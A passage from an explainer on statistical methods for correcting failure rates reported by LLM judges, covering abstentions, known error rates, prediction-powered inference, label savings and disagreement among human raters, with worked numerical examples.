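This is a reasonable way to find failures worth an analyst's time, but Rohlfs and colleagues say it would be wrong for a system that had to block harmful content. It also can't produce a failure rate, because nobody labelled the responses that the evaluators passed, so the number of missed failures is unknown.

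### How abstentions distort a failure rate

Suppose a judge abstains on 200 of 1,000 outputs, and half of those are failures. It rates the other 800 correctly and finds that 10% fail. There are 80 failures among the rated outputs and 100 among the rest, so the true failure rate is 18%. The reported rate depends on how the operator treats the abstentions:

| Treatment of the 200 abstentions | Reported failure rate |
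|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10% |
| Count them as passes | 8% |
| Count them as failures | 28% |

If the operator leaves them out, the error is

$$
\text{true rate} - \text{reported rate} = (1 - C)(a - r),
$$

where $C$ is coverage, $a$ is the failure rate among the abstentions and $r$ is the rate among the rated outputs. Here it is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.08. The error disappears only if the judge never abstains or if the abstentions fail exactly as often as the rest. An operator who makes the judge more cautious can therefore lower the reported failure rate without improving the product.

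Comparisons between products can go wrong too. Suppose a new version of the product writes more confusing answers, and the judge now abstains on 300 of them, half of which still fail. If 10% of the other 700 fail, the reported rate is still 10%, but the true rate has risen from 18% to 22%. Operators should at least publish coverage next to the failure rate, along with the lowest and highest possible failure rates, which are 8% and 28% in the first example.

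### Labelling a random sample of the abstentions

Human labels on a random sample of the abstentions remove this bias. If people label 50 of the 200 and call 25 of them failures, the estimate is

$$
0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 18\% .
$$

With a sample of 50, this estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Labelling all 200 would remove that margin but require four times as many labels.

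The sample has to be random. The estimate will be too high if reviewers start with the outputs that look most worrying, and probably too low if they skip the confusing ones. Operators who already send outputs to people for other reasons need a separate random sample, like the one Texas draws from its essays.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats the problem as one of missing data. An LLM judge rates every item, people rate a planned subsample, and the human ratings of the other items count as missing. An operator can then use how well the judge's ratings predict the human ratings to calculate how many human ratings are needed.

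### Correcting for known error rates

The example assumed that all the judge's verdicts were correct. In practice, its mistakes also distort the total. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that when a judge is biased towards or against particular systems, the error from that bias stays the same however many items a benchmark contains.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the total using two measured error rates. Applied to failures, sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.7, and 20% of outputs really fail. The judge then flags 0.9 × 20% = 18% of all outputs correctly and 0.3 × 80% = 24% wrongly, for a total of 42%. The correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, reverses this calculation:

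$$
\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1} = \frac{0.42 + 0.7 - 1}{0.9 + 0.7 - 1} = 0.20,
$$

where $\hat p$ is the share flagged, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity.

Operators estimate the two rates from outputs that both the judge and people have rated, so Lee and colleagues also widen the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates. They tested the method on the win rates of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

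The correction still works if failures are more common in the calibration set than in the new outputs, because it only requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both. MagicSchool's planted failures would violate this requirement. Suppose a judge catches every planted failure but only 60% of ordinary ones, and never flags a good response. If 10% of real responses fail, it flags 6% of all responses. An operator who used the sensitivity of 1 from the planted set would leave the estimated failure rate at 6%.

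Abstention causes the same difficulty, because a judge's error rates on the outputs it rated confidently don't apply to the ones it abstained on. The correction can fix the estimated failure rate for the rated outputs, but the operator still has to sample the abstentions to estimate theirs.

### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, works with any machine-learning system, however inaccurate. For a failure rate, it takes the judge's rate over all $N$ outputs and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on a random sample of $n$:

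$$
\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr) .
$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 if the judge flags an output, and $y$ is 1 if a person calls it a failure. Suppose the judge flags 42% of all outputs. In a random sample of 200, it flags 84 (42%) and people find 40 failures (20%), so it overstates the rate by 22 points, and the estimate is 42 − 22 = 20%.

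Unlike Lee and colleagues' correction, this method needs a sample with the same failure rate as the outputs in question. If the same judge were calibrated on a set in which half the outputs fail, it would overstate that set's failure rate by only 10 points, and the estimate would be 32% instead of 20%. A random sample of the current outputs avoids this problem, but an old calibration set may not.

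### How many human labels a judge can save

An operator with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of failures among them. The next table compares the options for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a true failure rate of 20% and a very large number of judged outputs:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 5.5 |
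| Lee and colleagues' correction | 10.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, verdicts given the best weight | 4.8 |

The judge makes the estimate worse in two of the three cases, because its many false alarms add more uncertainty than its verdicts remove. Giving the verdicts less weight fixes this. At the best weight, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels, which is 24% here.

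*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge at all if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. It also recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition an operator compares and tuning the judge's instructions on separate data.

Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven recent judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave a more precise corrected estimate than the same human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini did improve precision on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons. Under their formula, a judge must be more accurate for the correction to help when failures are rare. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 89% when 20% of outputs fail, and about 98% when 2% fail.

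Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in a paper subtitled *LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data*, proved that no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades. For example, suppose a system fails 10% of the time and the judge's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time. At best, the judge catches every failure and wrongly flags an equal number of good outputs. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so the judge saves 44% of the labels. As failures become rarer and the judge's errors fall at the same rate, the saving approaches 50% but never reaches it.

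To save more, the judge has to be wrong less often than the system fails. This is hard for a mature product. Rohlfs and colleagues note that once real failures are rare, false alarms far outnumber them even at a 1% false alarm rate.

### Keeping the judge's probabilities

A judge's probabilities can improve these corrections, because a "fail" verdict is the same whether the judge gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested this on regressions, which estimate how a label varies with other facts about a text. One regression estimated how much more often left- and right-leaning news outlets publish opinion than centrist outlets do.

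Their method gives each text a corrected value:

$$
\tilde y_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - g_i) .
$$

Here $g_i$ is the judge's probability that the output fails, $\pi_i$ is the output's chance of human review, and $S_i$ is 1 if it is reviewed and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge gives an output a 0.7 probability of failing, the chance of review is 10%, and a person would pass it, so the human label is 0. The corrected value is 0.7 without a review and 0.7 − 10 × 0.7 = −6.3 with one. The average is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 6.3 = 0, which matches the human label. The average matches whatever probability the judge gives, but the corrected values vary less when that probability is closer to the human label.

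Wang and Li obtained category probabilities from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for 3,575 news sentences, 2,974 online comments and 4,271 protest reports. Without human labels, using the probabilities gave smaller errors than using the models' top choices in only five of nine comparisons. With the correction, the probabilities gave smaller errors in all nine, by 3% to 21%.

They also trained a small model on the human labels to predict the rest, which serves a similar purpose to choosing the best weight. Keeping the probabilities then reduced the error by 0.6% to 4%, and all nine results were better than with human labels alone. At small budgets, this saved about 6% to 12% of the human labels on the news and protest data, and 0% to 6% on the comments. Storing the probabilities takes almost no resources, so even a small saving makes it worthwhile.

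The correction did not always reduce the error. On the protest reports, all three models' uncorrected probabilities gave smaller errors than either form of correction, because the models had little bias and the human sample added noise. But on the news sentences, Qwen3-32B's error was 16.8 points without correction and 9.8 with the simpler form. An analyst needs human labels to tell which situation applies.

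The same formula covers abstentions. A judge that withholds its verdict still has a probability that the output is a failure, and an operator without access to it can use 0.5. The operator can also review abstentions more often than other outputs, provided the formula uses each output's actual chance of review. If the judge is wrong on 5% of its verdicts and half of the abstentions are failures, reviewing abstentions about 2.3 times as often as rated outputs makes the best use of the labels.

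### When people disagree about what failed

All of these corrections reproduce the failure rate that the human labels would give, even when those labels are wrong. Suppose 20% of outputs fail, a judge is always right, and human reviewers mislabel 10% of outputs in each direction. The reviewers then call 26% of outputs failures. Measured against their labels, the judge seems to have a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.97. Lee and colleagues' correction and prediction-powered inference both change the judge's accurate 20% to 26%.

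*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to undo this when the operator knows the reviewers' error rates. The method also assumes that, for outputs with the same true label, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. This assumption is unlikely to hold if the same outputs are hard for both.

When careful people disagree, there may be no true label to recover. Lee and colleagues assume that people don't disagree or that a rule settles their disagreements, and the choice of rule can matter more than the correction. Suppose 45% of raters would fail each of the 200 abstentions in the earlier example. If one random rater labels each output, the estimated failure rate is 17%. If each label is instead the majority vote of a large pool, the rate is 8%, because most raters would pass each abstention. If 55% of raters would fail each one, the rate is 19% with random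 raters and 28% with majority votes. A ten-point shift in opinion therefore moves the majority-based rate by 20 points and the random-rater rate by two.

A panel of three falls between these targets. If each rater would fail an abstained output 45% of the time, the majority would fail it 43% of the time, for a total failure rate of 16.5%. Operators should therefore state how many people labelled each output and how they combined the labels. Guerdan and colleagues found that forcing raters to choose one verdict also hides those who would have accepted either.

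The choice of raters also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared six sizes of one model with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation with the average rating of three experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55. The correlation with the average rating of five crowd workers never exceeded 0.053. At a correlation of 0.55, the judge could reduce the number of expert labels needed by about 30%, but it would reduce the number of crowd-worker labels needed by almost none.

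If an operator checks a judge only on outputs whose raters disagreed, the selection itself lowers those raters' agreement with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* shows that this can make even another human rater, put in the judge's place, appear to outperform the original raters. The operator can avoid this by using one group of raters to select the outputs and another to measure agreement.

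### When few outputs have two human labels

Many operators collect only one human label per output, which is enough to estimate how often a random rater would call an output a failure. But if raters label half of the sampled abstentions as failures, the operator can't tell whether half are clear failures or whether raters would split evenly on every one.

Collecting a second human label on some of the outputs that got no verdict can show whether the judge fails to separate clear failures from clear passes or whether people disagree about the outputs themselves. If half of these outputs are clear failures and the rest are clear passes, two careful raters will always agree. If every output divides opinion evenly, they will agree only half the time. A stronger judge could reduce abstentions only in the first case.

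Sparse labels also make it hard to check whether a judge can replace a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test compares the judge with people who labelled the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts this test for datasets in which each person labelled only a few items. It compares the agreement among people with the agreement in panels that include the judge, so the same people don't have to label every item.

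Like the original, this version is too easy to pass when annotators rarely agree, so *AltRA-Test* recommends using it only if their chance-corrected agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement is most likely to fall below that level on the outputs where the evaluator abstains, so an operator should measure it separately on those outputs before using the test to justify replacing the people who review them.
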